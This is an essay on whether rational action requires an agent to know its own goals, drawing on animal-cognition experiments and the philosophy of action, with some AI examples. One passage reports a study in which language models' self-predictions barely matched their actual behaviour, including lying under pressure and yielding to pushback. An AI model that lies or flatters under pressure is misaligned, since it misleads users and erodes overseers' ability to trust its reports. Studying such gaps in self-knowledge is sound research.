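# Whether a rational agent must know its own goals, and what this means for judging AI behaviour

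## What "rational" and "knowing a goal" can mean

Rational behaviour usually means behaviour that suits the goals of the agent (anything that acts). Biologists, economists, psychologists and philosophers all use some version of this idea, and they apply it to people, animals, firms and computer programs. They disagree about what must happen inside an agent for its behaviour to count as rational. The agent may have to be aware of its goal, it may need only some inner record of the goal, or nothing inside it may matter as long as the behaviour serves the goal well. The answer affects what anyone can say about an AI system, because engineers can observe what the system does far more easily than they can find out what goals it has, if any.

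A starling can forage by walking, which uses little energy but brings in little food, or by flying, which uses more energy and brings in more food. In *To walk or to fly?* (2001), Bautista, Tinbergen and Kacelnik found that net energy gained over time predicted the birds' choices better than rival measures did, although no starling could name that quantity.

Suppose a person resigns from a secure job and gives a different reason each time friends ask why. The friends notice that every large decision the person has made in the past year, from refusing a promotion abroad to letting a lease run out, has made it easier for the person to move back to their home town.

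A thermostat keeps a room near 20 degrees. As the air cools, a strip of two metals inside the thermostat bends and closes a circuit, which switches on the heating.

The last case is a language model. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained one to avoid garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar when choosing ingredients for a dish. The model omitted all five for 4% of dishes before training and for about 92% afterwards. But when Agarwal asked it to list ingredients it would avoid that a traditional chef would use, it named on average 0.07 of the five after training, compared with 0.48 before.

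### Fitted, represented and known goals

In each of these cases, the agent's behaviour serves some outcome so well that an observer can predict the behaviour from that outcome, whatever is inside the agent. Such an outcome is a *fitted goal*.

A *represented goal* also requires an internal state that stands for the outcome and helps to cause the behaviour. A good fit does not show that any such state exists. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) describes a hunting spider, Portia, that follows a rule of thumb in a way that looks like planning. The spider appears to scan the terrain and then takes a long detour around an obstacle, losing sight of its prey on the way. Experiments showed that it picks its direction at each moment by whether there are horizontal lines in its field of vision, which happens to bring it to the prey.

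It is hard to say whether a thermostat represents a goal. Okasha notes that a system can produce goal-directed behaviour by having an inner state that represents the goal, comparing it with the actual state, and then changing the actual state. The setting on a thermostat's dial is arguably such an inner state, and Tugby's *Teleology* counts thermostats as arguably goal-directed systems. Anyone who thinks this is too loose a standard for representation has to say what else is needed.

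A *known goal* is a represented goal that the agent is also aware of having, and could therefore acknowledge, question or revise. The person who resigned does not yet know their goal in this sense, and they may or may not represent it. A wish to go home may have guided their decisions all year, or their friends may have seen a pattern in unrelated decisions. Their outward behaviour would look the same either way.

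It is even unclear how to test whether a language model knows its goals. Agarwal's trained model could hardly list what it avoided, but when Agarwal asked which ingredients it would personally use, its answers predicted its behaviour correctly 87.8% of the time, against 77.4% for a guess based on how often it avoided each ingredient overall. For other kinds of behaviour, such as giving in to pushback or lying under pressure, *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) found almost no relation between what models predicted about themselves and what they did (a correlation of 0.04, where 1 is a perfect match).

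Goals also differ in origin. Natural selection shaped the starling's foraging, and learning adjusted it to the laboratory. A manufacturer built the thermostat, and whoever turned the dial chose the 20 degrees. Agarwal's model acquired its habit in training, though a user might have got similar recipes from a model without that training by telling it to leave out the garlic. A goal's origin does not determine whether an agent represents or knows it. People can say that they want food, even though evolution gave them hunger. But origin may determine whose goal it is. Some philosophers hold that a machine has only *derived goals*, which it is said to have because of the purposes of its makers or users.

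Designers also differ in how much they fix in advance. With *prescribed behaviour*, the designer decides beforehand how the system responds to each situation, as with a traffic light on a timer. With a *prescribed goal*, the designer or user chooses the outcome and the system works out how to reach it, as when a driver gives a route planner a destination.

### Three conceptions of rationality

Like "goal", "rational" has no settled meaning. In 2006 the behavioural ecologist Alex Kacelnik argued that the question of whether animals are rational has no definite answer, because different disciplines use the word differently. He distinguished three conceptions of rationality, which Veit restates in *What to make of intransitive preferences?* (2024).

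Kacelnik's *PP-rationality* (for philosophy and psychology) concerns how an agent arrives at a belief, particularly whether it responds to appropriate reasons. Veit points out that philosophers and psychologists also care about actions, so the concept naturally extends to decisions. A plainer name is *process rationality*.

*E-rationality*, or *consistency rationality*, comes from economics and concerns an agent's choices rather than the process that produced them. Choices are rational in this sense if they are consistent with the agent maximising some quantity, which economists call utility. The best-known requirement is transitivity, which means that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. According to *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, economists use maximisation as a mathematical tool for describing a ranking of options and do not mean it literally.

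*B-rationality*, or biological rationality, also requires behaviour to maximise a quantity, but that quantity is always inclusive fitness, the spread of the agent's genes through itself and its relatives. The goal is therefore fixed, whereas consistency rationality allows almost any goal.

Of these, only process rationality concerns what happens inside the agent, and even it may not require the agent to know its goal. Veit remarks that the concept may require a capacity for introspection. Blaisdell (2018), in *Rationality*, requires only that the agent reason by logic, whatever the physical mechanism, so both animals and computing machines can qualify.

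One of Blaisdell's examples shows how an animal can appear to reason this way without reporting it. Rats learned that a light came before a tone, and separately that the same light came before food. When they later heard the tone alone, they looked in the feeder, as if they had inferred that the light must have come on. When they pressed a new lever and the tone followed, they did not look, as if they took their own action, rather than the light, to be the cause. This is evidence that the rats made an inference, but not that they knew they were making one.

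The same animal can be rational under one conception and irrational under another. In *Irrational choice and the value of information*, Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015) offered starlings two options. One gave food half the time, but the bird had to wait ten seconds to find out. The other gave food less often, but a signal straight after the choice showed whether food was coming. The birds could not use this information, yet they learned to choose the informative option 99.9% of the time. They kept choosing it even when the experimenters cut its chance of food to one in ten, and so lost 80% of the food they could have had. When given a direct choice between signals, they mostly picked the one for certain food over those for an even chance, so they had not misunderstood what the signals meant.

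A preference that steady is consistent, but it is a poor way to get food, so it is a biological failure if food stands in for fitness. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that in the wild, a predator that learns early that its prey will escape can give up the chase and hunt elsewhere, so a preference for early information would be useful. Whether the preference is a biological failure therefore depends on which environment we judge the bird in.

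Conversely, inconsistent choices can come from a systematic rule that saves time. *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?* (Berg and Gigerenzer, 2006) gives the example of a shopper with a long catalogue and little time, who compares only the first and last items and takes the better one. If the catalogue is reordered, the shopper may choose *b* when *a* is available, having earlier chosen *a* when *b* was available.

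An economist could reply that the order of the pages is part of what the shopper is choosing from, so the two situations differ and the choices are not inconsistent. Berg and Gigerenzer object that if apples on Monday and apples on Tuesday count as different goods, almost any pattern of choices becomes consistent and the test excludes very little. Veit concludes that no single account of rationality is the true one and that the right standard depends on the purpose. That seems correct, but it means that calling a bird or a program rational conveys little unless we specify which standard it meets.

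### Goals and functions

A behaviour's function can differ from its goal, and this also matters for judging behaviour from outside. The *function* of a trait or device is the effect for which selection or a builder produced it. Often the function of a behaviour is also its goal. For example, a bird's courtship dance has the function of attracting mates, and it sounds just as natural to say that attracting mates is the goal.

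In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright illustrated this with freshwater plankton, which move up and down over the course of a day. He argued that the goal of the movement is to keep the light around them roughly constant, which one can test with artificial lamps. He thought the movement's function was to keep their oxygen supply constant.

Okasha accepts the distinction but corrects the biology. Light is the main cue the animals respond to, but the benefit is probably avoiding predators, and oxygen is unlikely to be the reason. Recent fieldwork by Dickerson, Jechow and colleagues (2026), reported in *High-resolution in situ imaging reveals size-specific moonlight responses in zooplankton*, supports him. They describe light as the main immediate trigger and say that plankton sink by day to escape harmful ultraviolet radiation and predators that hunt by sight. The German lake they studied had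 enough oxygen at every depth to rule out a shortage relevant to the migration. The plankton's behaviour therefore fits the goal of staying in dim water, though its main function is to avoid predators.

Okasha also limits what this example shows. Goal and function can differ here because darkness and safety go together but are not the same thing. When a behaviour achieves its goal and this in turn causes the benefit, selection has favoured both effects, and which one we call the function is partly a matter of convention.

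Okasha separates three debates in which "goal" means different things, and much confusion comes from moving between them. In the middle of the twentieth century, biologists and philosophers asked what makes living processes seem purposeful, including a tadpole's growth into a frog and a body's control of its temperature. Researchers on animal cognition ask whether an animal acts because it has a mental representation of an outcome. An insect flying towards a light would count as goal-directed in the mid-century debate but not in the animal cognition debate. Evolutionary biologists use "goal" to mean function. They often write as if an organism were pursuing its own reproductive success, and may say that worker honeybees eat other workers' eggs because they want the queen's offspring reared instead, although the bees have no such desire.

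He doubts that the processes discussed in the mid-century debate have much in common, except perhaps an inner representation of the end state. He thinks that some animals probably do act on represented goals. He also defends evolutionary talk of goals as a useful shorthand, provided that an organism's traits all serve the same goal. An ant infected with the liver fluke does not meet this condition. It still forages, which helps it survive, but every evening it climbs a blade of grass and clamps itself to the tip, which helps the parasite because a sheep may swallow the ant.

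### Reward signals, policies and language models

AI systems also have a similar gap between what produces a behaviour and what the behaviour tracks, and describing it requires a few technical terms.

A *reward signal* is a number that a training procedure assigns to a system's behaviour. The procedure then adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In Agarwal's experiment, the reward was the fraction of the five unwanted ingredients missing from a recipe.

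A *policy* is the rule a system uses to choose an action in each situation, or to assign probabilities to different actions. A *trained policy* is the rule that training produces, and it keeps working even when the system receives no reward.

A *language model* is a neural network, which is a program with a very large number of adjustable numerical settings. It takes in text and calculates how likely each possible next fragment is. It writes by selecting a fragment, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Developers first train it to predict a vast amount of text. They then usually *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on selected examples or with a reward signal. The model is then the policy, and the fragments of text are its actions.

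Agarwal wanted a model that does not cook with five particular ingredients. The reward penalised the words for those ingredients wherever they appeared, and the model learned to avoid the words quite generally. When asked what a professional chef would typically use, the reward-trained model included at least one of the five for about 14% of dishes, compared with 93% for the untrained model. It had learned to track something close to what its designer wanted, but not the same thing. We therefore cannot infer from a reward's purpose alone which goal the trained system's behaviour fits, let alone whether the system represents a goal.

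### Four positions

Some hold that an agent acts rationally only if it knows its goal. This view is close to the philosopher Donald Davidson's argument that a creature without language cannot have beliefs or desires. Others, such as the psychologist Anthony Dickinson, require the agent to represent its goal but not to know it. As Okasha explains, Dickinson counts a rat's lever press as goal-directed if it depends on whether the rat currently values the food and on whether pressing produces it. For those who follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, the goal only has to fit the agent's behaviour, since his *intentional stance* means predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. And some maintain that a programmed goal belongs to the programmer, regardless of how well the machine's behaviour fits it or what the machine represents.

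## The view that a rational agent must know what it is after

When people act for reasons, they can usually say what they are doing and what for. Someone hurrying down a street can tell a friend that they are going to the pharmacy to get something for a child's cough. On the most demanding account of rational action, this ability is part of acting for a reason, so an agent that could not say this even to itself would not be acting for a reason, however well its behaviour served some outcome.

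The main arguments for this account come from Elizabeth Anscombe, Christine Korsgaard and Donald Davidson, and each concerns a different kind of knowledge. Anscombe's is about knowing what one is doing, Korsgaard's about knowing one's *end* (philosophers' word for a goal someone acts to achieve), and Davidson's about knowing that one has beliefs. Someone could have one kind of knowledge and lack another, so each argument needs to be tested separately.

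### Knowing what one is doing

In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) asked what sets intentional actions apart from everything else people do. Her answer, quoted in O'Brien's *Actions and questions*, is that we can ask "Why?" about them in a particular sense, as a request for a reason for acting. If a noise makes someone knock a cup off a table, "I was startled" explains what happened but does not give a reason for acting.

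The question does not apply if the person can truthfully reply "I did not know I was doing that". A man may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it is his neighbour's. He is then intentionally sawing a plank but not intentionally sawing his neighbour's plank, even though the two are the same act. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention*, the question also does not apply if the agent learned of the action only by observing it, like someone who notices in a mirror that they are tapping a foot.

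Anscombe held that people know their intentional actions *without observation*. For example, a person writing with their eyes shut can still say what they are writing. Such knowledge does not by itself make a movement intentional, since people also know without observation that their body has jerked as they fall asleep.

Anscombe uses an example to explain how agents can know what they are doing without looking. A man goes round the shops with a list while a detective follows him and writes down whatever he buys. If the man buys margarine and the detective writes "butter", the mistake is in the detective's list, but if the man's own list says "butter", the mistake is in what he bought. An agent's knowledge of their own action, which Anscombe called *practical knowledge*, is like the man's list because it guides what happens instead of recording it.

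Guidance of this sort does not by itself require awareness, since a thermostat's setting also guides the heating. But the shopper, unlike the thermostat, can answer the question "Why?".

This answer often includes the goal. Anscombe imagined a man who moves his arm up and down, which works a pump, which fills a house's water supply, which poisons the people inside. If each answer to "Why are you doing that?" gives the next item in the series, the last item is his goal, and he knows it in the same way he knows the rest. Frey (2023) reads Anscombe as holding that knowing what one is doing and knowing the supposed good of doing it are the same knowledge.

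But Anscombe left room for action without a known goal. She held that the question "Why?" still applies when the answer is "for no particular reason" or "I don't know why I did it". So the person who resigned from a secure job and gave friends a different reason each time could have resigned intentionally without knowing what the resignation was for. She also thought that animals can have intentions "though lacking any distinct expression of intention", and gave the example of a cat stalking a bird (quoted in *See, Its Eye is Fixed on It*, 2020). An argument from Anscombe that rational agents must know their goals therefore needs the further premise that rational action requires more than intentional action.

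Davidson thought that even her claim about knowing one's actions was too strong. In *Knowing Achievements*, Stathopoulos discusses a case in which a man presses hard as he writes to make ten legible carbon copies, but has no idea whether the pressure is reaching the last sheet. Davidson argued that if it is, the man is making ten copies intentionally without knowing that he is. Similarly, a man who writes a will to provide for his children may doubt until he dies that he has done so.

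The copier does not know one of the things he is doing, but he knows what he is after. He could hardly wonder whether he was succeeding if he did not know what would count as success. The case therefore counts against the claim that agents must know their actions, but not against the claim that they must know their goals. Davidson also accepted that an agent always knows what he is doing under some description, and the copier knows that he is writing and pressing hard.

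Stathopoulos defends Anscombe by pointing out that such cases all involve what he calls achievements, such as winning a race or outliving an enemy. Nobody can be doing these now unless they will later have done them. It is much harder to imagine someone intentionally cutting a strawberry in half without knowing it. Perhaps, then, achievements are never intentional. The copier intentionally presses hard, and ten copies may result, just as a lottery player buys a ticket and may win. The comparison seems weak, because pressing harder makes the tenth copy more likely, whereas the player cannot influence the draw.

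A different defence relies on the point, made in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), that someone can be doing something without going on to succeed. A pedestrian is crossing the road even if a car hits them at the first step. So the copier may know that he is making ten copies, even if the last one fails. This defence is more convincing, but it makes knowing what one is doing very close to knowing what one is trying to do. *Understanding "Practical Knowledge"*, which is broadly sympathetic to Anscombe, still concludes that agents do not always know without observation what they are intentionally doing.

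### Taking something as an end

Korsgaard's argument is more directly about goals. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), she considers the principle that people should take the means to their ends and observes that a principle can guide someone only if they could fail to follow it.

If a person's end were simply whatever they were most inclined to pursue at the time, a student who means to pass an exam but goes to the cinema the night before would have made no mistake. When she left the house she was more inclined to see a film, so the film would be her end, and going to the cinema would be an excellent means to it. The same would be true of anyone, whatever they did. Nobody could ever fail to take the means to their ends, so the principle that we should take them would rule nothing out.

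Korsgaard concludes that to have an end, an agent must *take* it as an end, which means committing to it and treating that commitment as a reason to act even when other things are more tempting. Being drawn towards something is not enough. The agent must know what the end is, since nobody can commit to something they have no idea of, but it does not have to think about the end all the time.

Korsgaard also thinks that humans can step back from whatever moves them and ask whether it gives them a good reason. In *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?*, Melis and Monsó (2023) draw on her *Fellow Creatures* for two marks of such reflection: the agent identifies something as a reason, and it assesses that reason in thought.

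Nomy Arpaly's case of Emily, in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), challenges the idea that people act rationally only when they reflect like this. Emily has long believed that she should get a doctorate in chemistry, but in the doctoral programme she becomes restless and sad. The research makes little use of her talents and requires some that she lacks, and the students who enjoy it are very unlike her. She registers all of this, yet whenever she thinks about her future she decides that her feelings are groundless. One day she leaves on an impulse and calls herself lazy and irrational. Arpaly argues that leaving was more rational than staying would have been, because Emily's feelings responded to good reasons and her considered judgement did not.

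A defender of Korsgaard can reply that Emily's behaviour was sensible but not reasoned. A thyroid disorder might also have made her restless enough to leave. Leaving would have done her just as much good, but we would not call her rational for leaving.

Unlike someone with a thyroid disorder, though, Arpaly's Emily would probably have calmed down if her supervisor had moved her to a project that suited her. Her departure depended on the facts that made it a good idea. The reply is still right that she did not reason her way to leaving and could not have defended the decision to anyone. Whether this makes the decision less than rational depends on whether acting for a reason requires reasoning, which is the point in dispute.

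The case also shows less about goals than it may seem to. Emily fails to recognise that her situation gives her a reason to leave, but she may still know that she wants work she is good at.

### Reasons of one's own without reflection

Hurley argues in *Making sense of animals* that philosophers who require a rational agent to reflect *overintellectualise* the mind. They expect reasons for action to work like reasons for belief, which people weigh and defend in argument. She holds that an unconscious reason can still be a person's own, as in some cases of self-deception, and asks why we should demand more of animals than of people. She sets two other requirements in place of reflection.

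One requirement is that a reason must connect with the agent's other reasons and with what it perceives. An agent with a goal tries different means as circumstances change, and can use the same means for different goals. Emily seems to meet this requirement if she would have stayed in the programme for a better project.

Hurley also requires that the agent be able to make mistakes. There has to be a difference between pursuing one end badly and pursuing another well. That difference was missing in the case of the student at the cinema, and it is missing in the case of a thermostat. If a thermostat set to 20 degrees keeps the room at 17, nothing in its own dispositions makes this a failure to reach 20 rather than a success in reaching 17.

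Korsgaard and Hurley agree that an agent with reasons must be able to go wrong, but they disagree about what makes this possible. Korsgaard attributes it to the agent's commitment to an end. Hurley attributes it to complex control, such as trying out alternatives in imagination before acting, combined with a history of evolution or culture that gives the system functions it can fail to perform.

The appeal to functions raises a problem. Plankton that stay in dim water and still get eaten have failed at the behaviour's function but not at its goal. Hurley needs agents to be able to fail at their goals, and it is not obvious that evolutionary history alone can make that possible.

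She admits that her case is not conclusive, but adds that philosophers have not explained what makes anyone follow one rule rather than another, even a person who can talk about the rule. Suppose someone reasons correctly about who outranks whom but gets the equivalent reasoning about quantities wrong. They may have misapplied a general rule, or correctly applied a rule that covers only social rank. Korsgaard's view faces a similar problem, since we still have to say which end an agent has committed to.

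Hurley argues that an animal can act for reasons in some situations but not in others that are logically alike. She calls these areas of competence *islands* of practical rationality. Her main example is Sheba, a chimpanzee that Sarah Boysen studied. When Sheba pointed to one of two dishes of sweets, another chimpanzee got that dish and she got the other. She kept pointing to the larger amount. Boysen then replaced the sweets with numerals, which Sheba had already learned, and Sheba immediately began choosing the smaller number, so that she got more. When Boysen brought back the sweets, Sheba again pointed to the larger amount.

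Sheba may have understood the rule all along but been unable to stop herself from pointing at the larger pile. Hurley doubts this because of a later test in which chimpanzees chose between a dish of sweets and a numeral. If impulse were the whole problem, the visible sweets should have been especially hard to resist, yet three of the five animals did as well as they had with two numerals. Hurley says that her argument needs only the possibility of such islands, and the experiment illustrates that possibility. But the experiment does not show whether Sheba knew what she was after. She may have been aware of wanting more sweets, even though she could pursue them sensibly only when they were out of sight.

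### Knowing that one has beliefs

In *Rational Animals* (1982), Davidson denies that an animal like Sheba has reasons at all. He discusses a story by the philosopher Norman Malcolm in which a dog chases a cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and climbs a maple. The dog doesn't see this, so it runs to the oak and paws at the trunk. Malcolm thought it natural to say that the dog believes the cat is in the oak.

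Davidson objects that nobody can have just one belief. To believe that a cat is in an oak, a creature needs many other beliefs about cats and trees, and it is unclear which of them the dog has. He then argues that anyone who has beliefs must be capable of surprise. Someone who expects to find a coin in their pocket is surprised to find the pocket empty. Surprise, unlike being startled, involves realising that one's earlier belief was false. Davidson concludes that a creature with beliefs must have the concept of a belief as something that may be true or mistaken, and he thinks it can acquire this concept only through language.

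Davidson requires knowledge about beliefs, and this requirement affects goals only indirectly. He holds that beliefs, desires and intentions require one another, so a creature without beliefs cannot want or intend anything. If the argument works, it excludes more creatures than the other two do. Anscombe, for example, allows that a cat can intend to catch a bird.

The step from belief to surprise is the easiest to doubt. Melis and Monsó imagine a thirsty gazelle that looks round a waterhole, sees no predators and comes to believe that it is safe to drink. It then hears a rustle in the bushes, comes to believe the opposite and runs. To correct its belief, the gazelle only had to think about predators, not about its own beliefs. Davidson could answer that the gazelle was merely startled, and that we say it had a belief because this is a convenient way to describe its behaviour. To make progress,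 we would need to know whether any animal treats information as possibly misleading.

Philosophers often link reflection to the ability to answer questions such as "Why do you believe that?", which would limit it to creatures with language. Melis and Monsó propose testing for it without speech, by seeing whether an animal responds to an *undermining defeater*. This is a reason to stop trusting a piece of evidence, but not a reason to believe the opposite of what the evidence suggests. If a friend's watch turns out to be broken, you should no longer rely on it, but you have not learned that the time it shows is wrong. To respond to such a reason, an animal has to pick out something as evidence and judge it likely to mislead, so it would show both of Korsgaard's marks of reflection.

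They find some promising experiments. Cheney and Seyfarth repeatedly played vervet monkeys one individual's call signalling an approaching group when no group was there. The listeners came to ignore that call, and fairly quickly dismissed a different call about other groups if it came from the same individual. Takaoka and colleagues found that dogs tended to stop following a person's directions after that person had misled them, but they followed a new person's directions.

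Krachun and colleagues used lenses to make a large grape look small and a small grape look large. Every chimpanzee they tested chose the grape that was really larger. The animals could have learned a rule to pick whichever grape looked smaller, but chimpanzees usually need hundreds of trials to learn such a rule, as Sheba's trouble with the sweets suggests. They more likely understood that the lenses were distorting what they saw.

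None of these experimenters set out to study undermining defeaters. The monkeys also only paid less attention to the unreliable caller in the new situation, whereas Melis and Monsó would have liked to see them ignore it from the start. Still, the evidence is good enough that we should not assume reflection requires language. But it concerns beliefs, not goals. The chimpanzees judged which grape was larger, and nothing suggests they considered whether they should want a larger one.

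Proust (2006), in *Rationality and metacognition in non-human animals*, has a more basic objection to taking human reflection as the standard. She argues that people's explanations of their behaviour serve largely to justify it to others and may be wrong about what caused it, and that experiments can check whether they are. She suggests asking instead whether an agent tends to revise its strategies when they fail, which an animal can do without being able to report anything.

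### What knowing a goal makes possible

Revising a strategy usually means finding a better way to reach the same goal. To criticise the goal itself, an agent has to be aware of it and able to compare it with other things it cares about. Goals can also change without reflection, as when an animal falls ill after eating a food and no longer wants it, but the animal has not concluded that the food was a bad thing to want.

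Anscombe held that when someone wants something, we can always ask what for, until they tell us what is desirable about it. Suppose friends of the person who resigned point out that all the person's big decisions in the past year have made it easier to move home. The person realises this is true and, when asked what for, says they want to be near their parents. A friend can now mention that the parents are planning to move abroad. Nobody could have used this fact to change the person's mind before, because the person had not acknowledged any goal it was relevant to.

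Emily's feelings led her to leave a programme that was wrong for her. But because she did not recognise what they were responding to, she could not tell whether to give up chemistry or look for a different laboratory, or check whether she was making a mistake. If she had known her reasons, she might have left earlier, or transferred.

This is a good argument that an agent needs to know its goals to criticise and deliberately revise them, but it does not show that an agent needs to know a goal to pursue it rationally. Knowing a goal also does not guarantee that the agent will revise it, since people with an addiction may know exactly what they want, wish they did not want it, and pursue it anyway.

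## The view that the goal must be represented but need not be known

A hungry rat that has learned to press a lever for food cannot say what it is doing or ask whether the food is worth the effort. It may still press because it wants food and expects pressing to produce it. Some psychologists and philosophers think this is enough for acting for a reason. On this view, the rat must have internal states that represent the food and the link between pressing and food, and these states must together cause the pressing, but the rat need not be aware of either state.

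### Beliefs and desires without awareness

Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, restate their 1990 argument that we should explain an animal's action by its beliefs and desires only if experiments show that the animal believes the action will bring about some result and desires that result. The belief and the desire must also fit together rationally. For example, a rat's belief that pressing a lever produces food makes pressing sensible only if the rat wants food.

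The philosopher Fred Dretske reached a similar view by asking how a thought can explain behaviour. In *Minimal rationality* (2006), he counts an animal as minimally rational if it acts for reasons, good or bad. Behaviour can be useful without meeting this standard. Blinking, for example, protects the eye, but people do not usually blink for a reason.

Dretske thought that what an internal state means must help to explain why it causes the behaviour. In one of his examples, a bird eats a poisonous butterfly, vomits and avoids such butterflies from then on. The sight of the wing pattern puts the bird's brain into a certain state, which now stops the bird from pecking because that state went with a nasty meal in the past. The bird will also avoid a harmless insect with the same pattern. It then has a reason, but a bad one, because the state misrepresents the insect. Dretske relied on learning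 because he thought that it, unlike a designer's wiring, lets a state's meaning shape what the state does.

### The outcome-devaluation test

To find out whether an animal has such states, Dickinson and his colleague Christopher Adams developed the *outcome-devaluation test*. A hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. Away from the lever, the experimenter then makes the pellets less attractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill of them or by making it ill after it eats them. The rat then returns to the lever, which no longer delivers anything.

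If training merely created a connection between seeing the lever and pressing it, the rat should press as much as before. The illness has not changed that connection, because the rat has never pressed the lever and then felt sick. But if the rat presses because it expects pellets and wants them, it should press less as soon as it returns to the lever. The experimenter withholds food in this final stage because the rat could otherwise learn from new experience that pressing now produces something nasty.

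In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson gave hungry rats one food for pressing a lever and another regardless of what they did. They then used illness to make some rats averse to the first food and others averse to the second. The rats averse to the food they had worked for pressed the lever less than the others. Illness alone could not explain this difference, because all the rats had been ill.

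*The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a version of the devaluation test with two actions, in which a rat presses a lever for pellets and pulls a chain for sugar solution. After the rat has had its fill of one of these, it does less of the action that used to produce it. The same review describes a companion test, *contingency degradation*, in which food starts to arrive whether or not the rat presses. The food is as good as ever, but pressing no longer affects whether it arrives, and the rat presses less. Devaluation therefore tests for the desire, and contingency degradation tests for the belief. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* lists both as requirements for goal-directed behaviour.

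The same reasoning applies to the person who resigned from a secure job without knowing that all their decisions were bringing them closer to home. Suppose they visit their home town and have a miserable week. If a wish to go back was guiding their decisions, they should become more willing to take jobs elsewhere, even if they never notice why. If their friends had seen a pattern in unrelated decisions, the visit should make little difference to where they are willing to work.

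Heyes and Dickinson describe experiments by Dickinson and Dawson in which rats worked for sugar solution while hungry and then became thirsty instead. A thirsty rat ought to value a sweet drink differently from a dry pellet, but the rats' behaviour changed only if they had previously tried both while thirsty. An experimenter who did not know this could wrongly conclude that the rats had no desires about the outcome.

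In *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, Butterfill (2001) reports a similar effect with illness. A rat learns to press for sugar solution, becomes ill after drinking some, and has no contact with sugar until the test. In the test, it presses as vigorously as a rat that still likes sugar. It stops only after it has encountered the solution again and recoiled from it.

This seems to be the opposite of what Adams and Dickinson found, but they paired the food with illness several times, so their rats could taste it again after first becoming ill. Butterfill's rat had no chance to discover that it now disliked sugar. Both results suggest that pressing depends on what the rat has learned about the value of the food, which may not yet reflect how its body would now react to it.

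### When the goal drops out

*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) credits Dickinson's group with first showing that rats trained extensively to press a lever for food keep pressing when they no longer want the food. Adams published an early demonstration in 1982. The usual explanation is that the pressing has become a *habit*, triggered by the lever itself. In the terms of *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, the rat once acted with its goal in memory and now acts without it.

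An observer who only watched the rat earn its food would notice little change. The pressing still serves the same outcome, so food remains a fitted goal, but it is no longer a represented one. This is strong evidence that a goal can be fitted without being represented, because the change happens in one animal and with one action.

Researchers have found it much harder to produce habits in people. In one study, participants who trained for three days to earn snacks were less sensitive to devaluation than those who trained for one. De Wit and colleagues tried five times between 2011 and 2016 to show such an effect, including two attempts to replicate the snack study, and failed each time.

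In one experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. A square on the left of a screen meant that they would get a shock to the left wrist unless they pressed the left pedal in time, and the right side worked the same way. Some students practised twice with each signal and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, told the students that this wrist was safe, and checked whether they still pressed the pedal that had protected it. Students who had practised more were no more likely to press it.

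Most everyday habits have far more than thirty-three repetitions behind them. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) found that longer training produced habits in people who played a game-like mobile app in their daily lives. But repetition cannot be the whole explanation, because the most engaged players were more likely to remain goal-directed, even though they trained more and earned more rewards.

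A failure to adjust in these experiments is also hard to interpret because, as de Wit and colleagues point out, it could come from a strong habit or from weak control by the goal. *Hierarchical Action Control* likewise cautions that showing that an action is a habit is not straightforward. And because the students had heard which wrist was safe, their success at adjusting does not show whether a represented goal would have been enough without awareness. The rat experiments are more useful for that question because they do not depend on the rat being able to reflect on what it wants.

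### Chicks that chased their food away

An animal can also look as if it is pursuing a goal without knowing how its actions affect the outcome. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, trained 40 hungry four-day-old chicks to eat from a cup in a long, narrow runway. He then made the cup move whenever a chick moved. For 20 of the chicks, the cup moved in the same direction and twice as far. A chick that walked ten centimetres towards the cup ended up ten centimetres further from it, and could reach it only by walking away from it.

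The chicks had ten trials a day for ten days. Those that had to walk away from the cup to reach it did so within a minute on 35% of trials when only the cup moved, and on 22% when everything they could see moved with it. For the other chicks, the cup moved half as far as they did, and they succeeded on 99% and 94% of trials. When Hershberger switched the apparatus off, every group succeeded on at least 96% of trials, so the chicks that had failed wanted the food and could walk to it.

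Heyes and Dickinson treat such behaviour as failing their test, because a chick that believed that running towards the cup would bring it closer should have given up that belief. Their critics Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff replied that the chicks got food on about 30% of trials, which might be enough to sustain the belief.

Heyes and Dickinson answer with data from a pigeon. The bird had learned that a small visual signal meant food was coming, and it pecked at the signal. The experimenters then cancelled the food whenever it pecked. Eventually the signal no longer predicted food, and the bird stopped pecking. Food then followed the signal again, so the pecking came back, and the cycle repeated. If the bird had been acting on a belief about what pecking achieved, getting food when it didn't peck should have encouraged it to keep holding back rather than to start pecking again.

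Something similar happened to the chicks for which only the cup moved. Each chick improved at first by heading for a strip of glitter tape that marked where it would meet the cup. Then it began turning towards the cup too early, which drove the cup away. Hershberger attributes this decline to a conflict between two intentions, to be at the tape and to be at the cup.

He thinks a chick does have an intention, which is to see the cup loom larger, and that its legs work automatically to reduce the difference between what it sees and what it intends to see. Reversing the effect of its movements makes that difference grow, much as a thermostat connected to a cooler instead of a heater would make a cold room colder. If he is right, the chick represents its goal but not the link between its steps and that goal. It would then meet one of Heyes and Dickinson's criteria but not the other, which would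 have allowed it to change its method.

One chick did better, failing on only 6 of its last 60 trials. It sidestepped along the runway with its head up, apparently ignoring the cup, until the glitter tape was directly in front of it, and then lowered its head to eat. But whenever it lowered its head too early or too late, it chased the cup away like the others.

An agent that fails in this way may still have the relevant belief. A driver reversing a trailer for the first time may know which way to turn the wheel and still turn it the wrong way. But most drivers improve with practice, whereas half the chicks whose whole surroundings moved never mastered even the shortest distance.

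The strange runway was also necessary because researchers have to break the usual link between action and outcome to tell an animal acting automatically from one acting for a reason. Heyes and Dickinson argue that evolution makes unthinking behaviour look rational in the conditions an animal normally faces. Walking towards food almost always brings the food closer, so both animals will look alike.

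### Wanting something without knowing what it is good for

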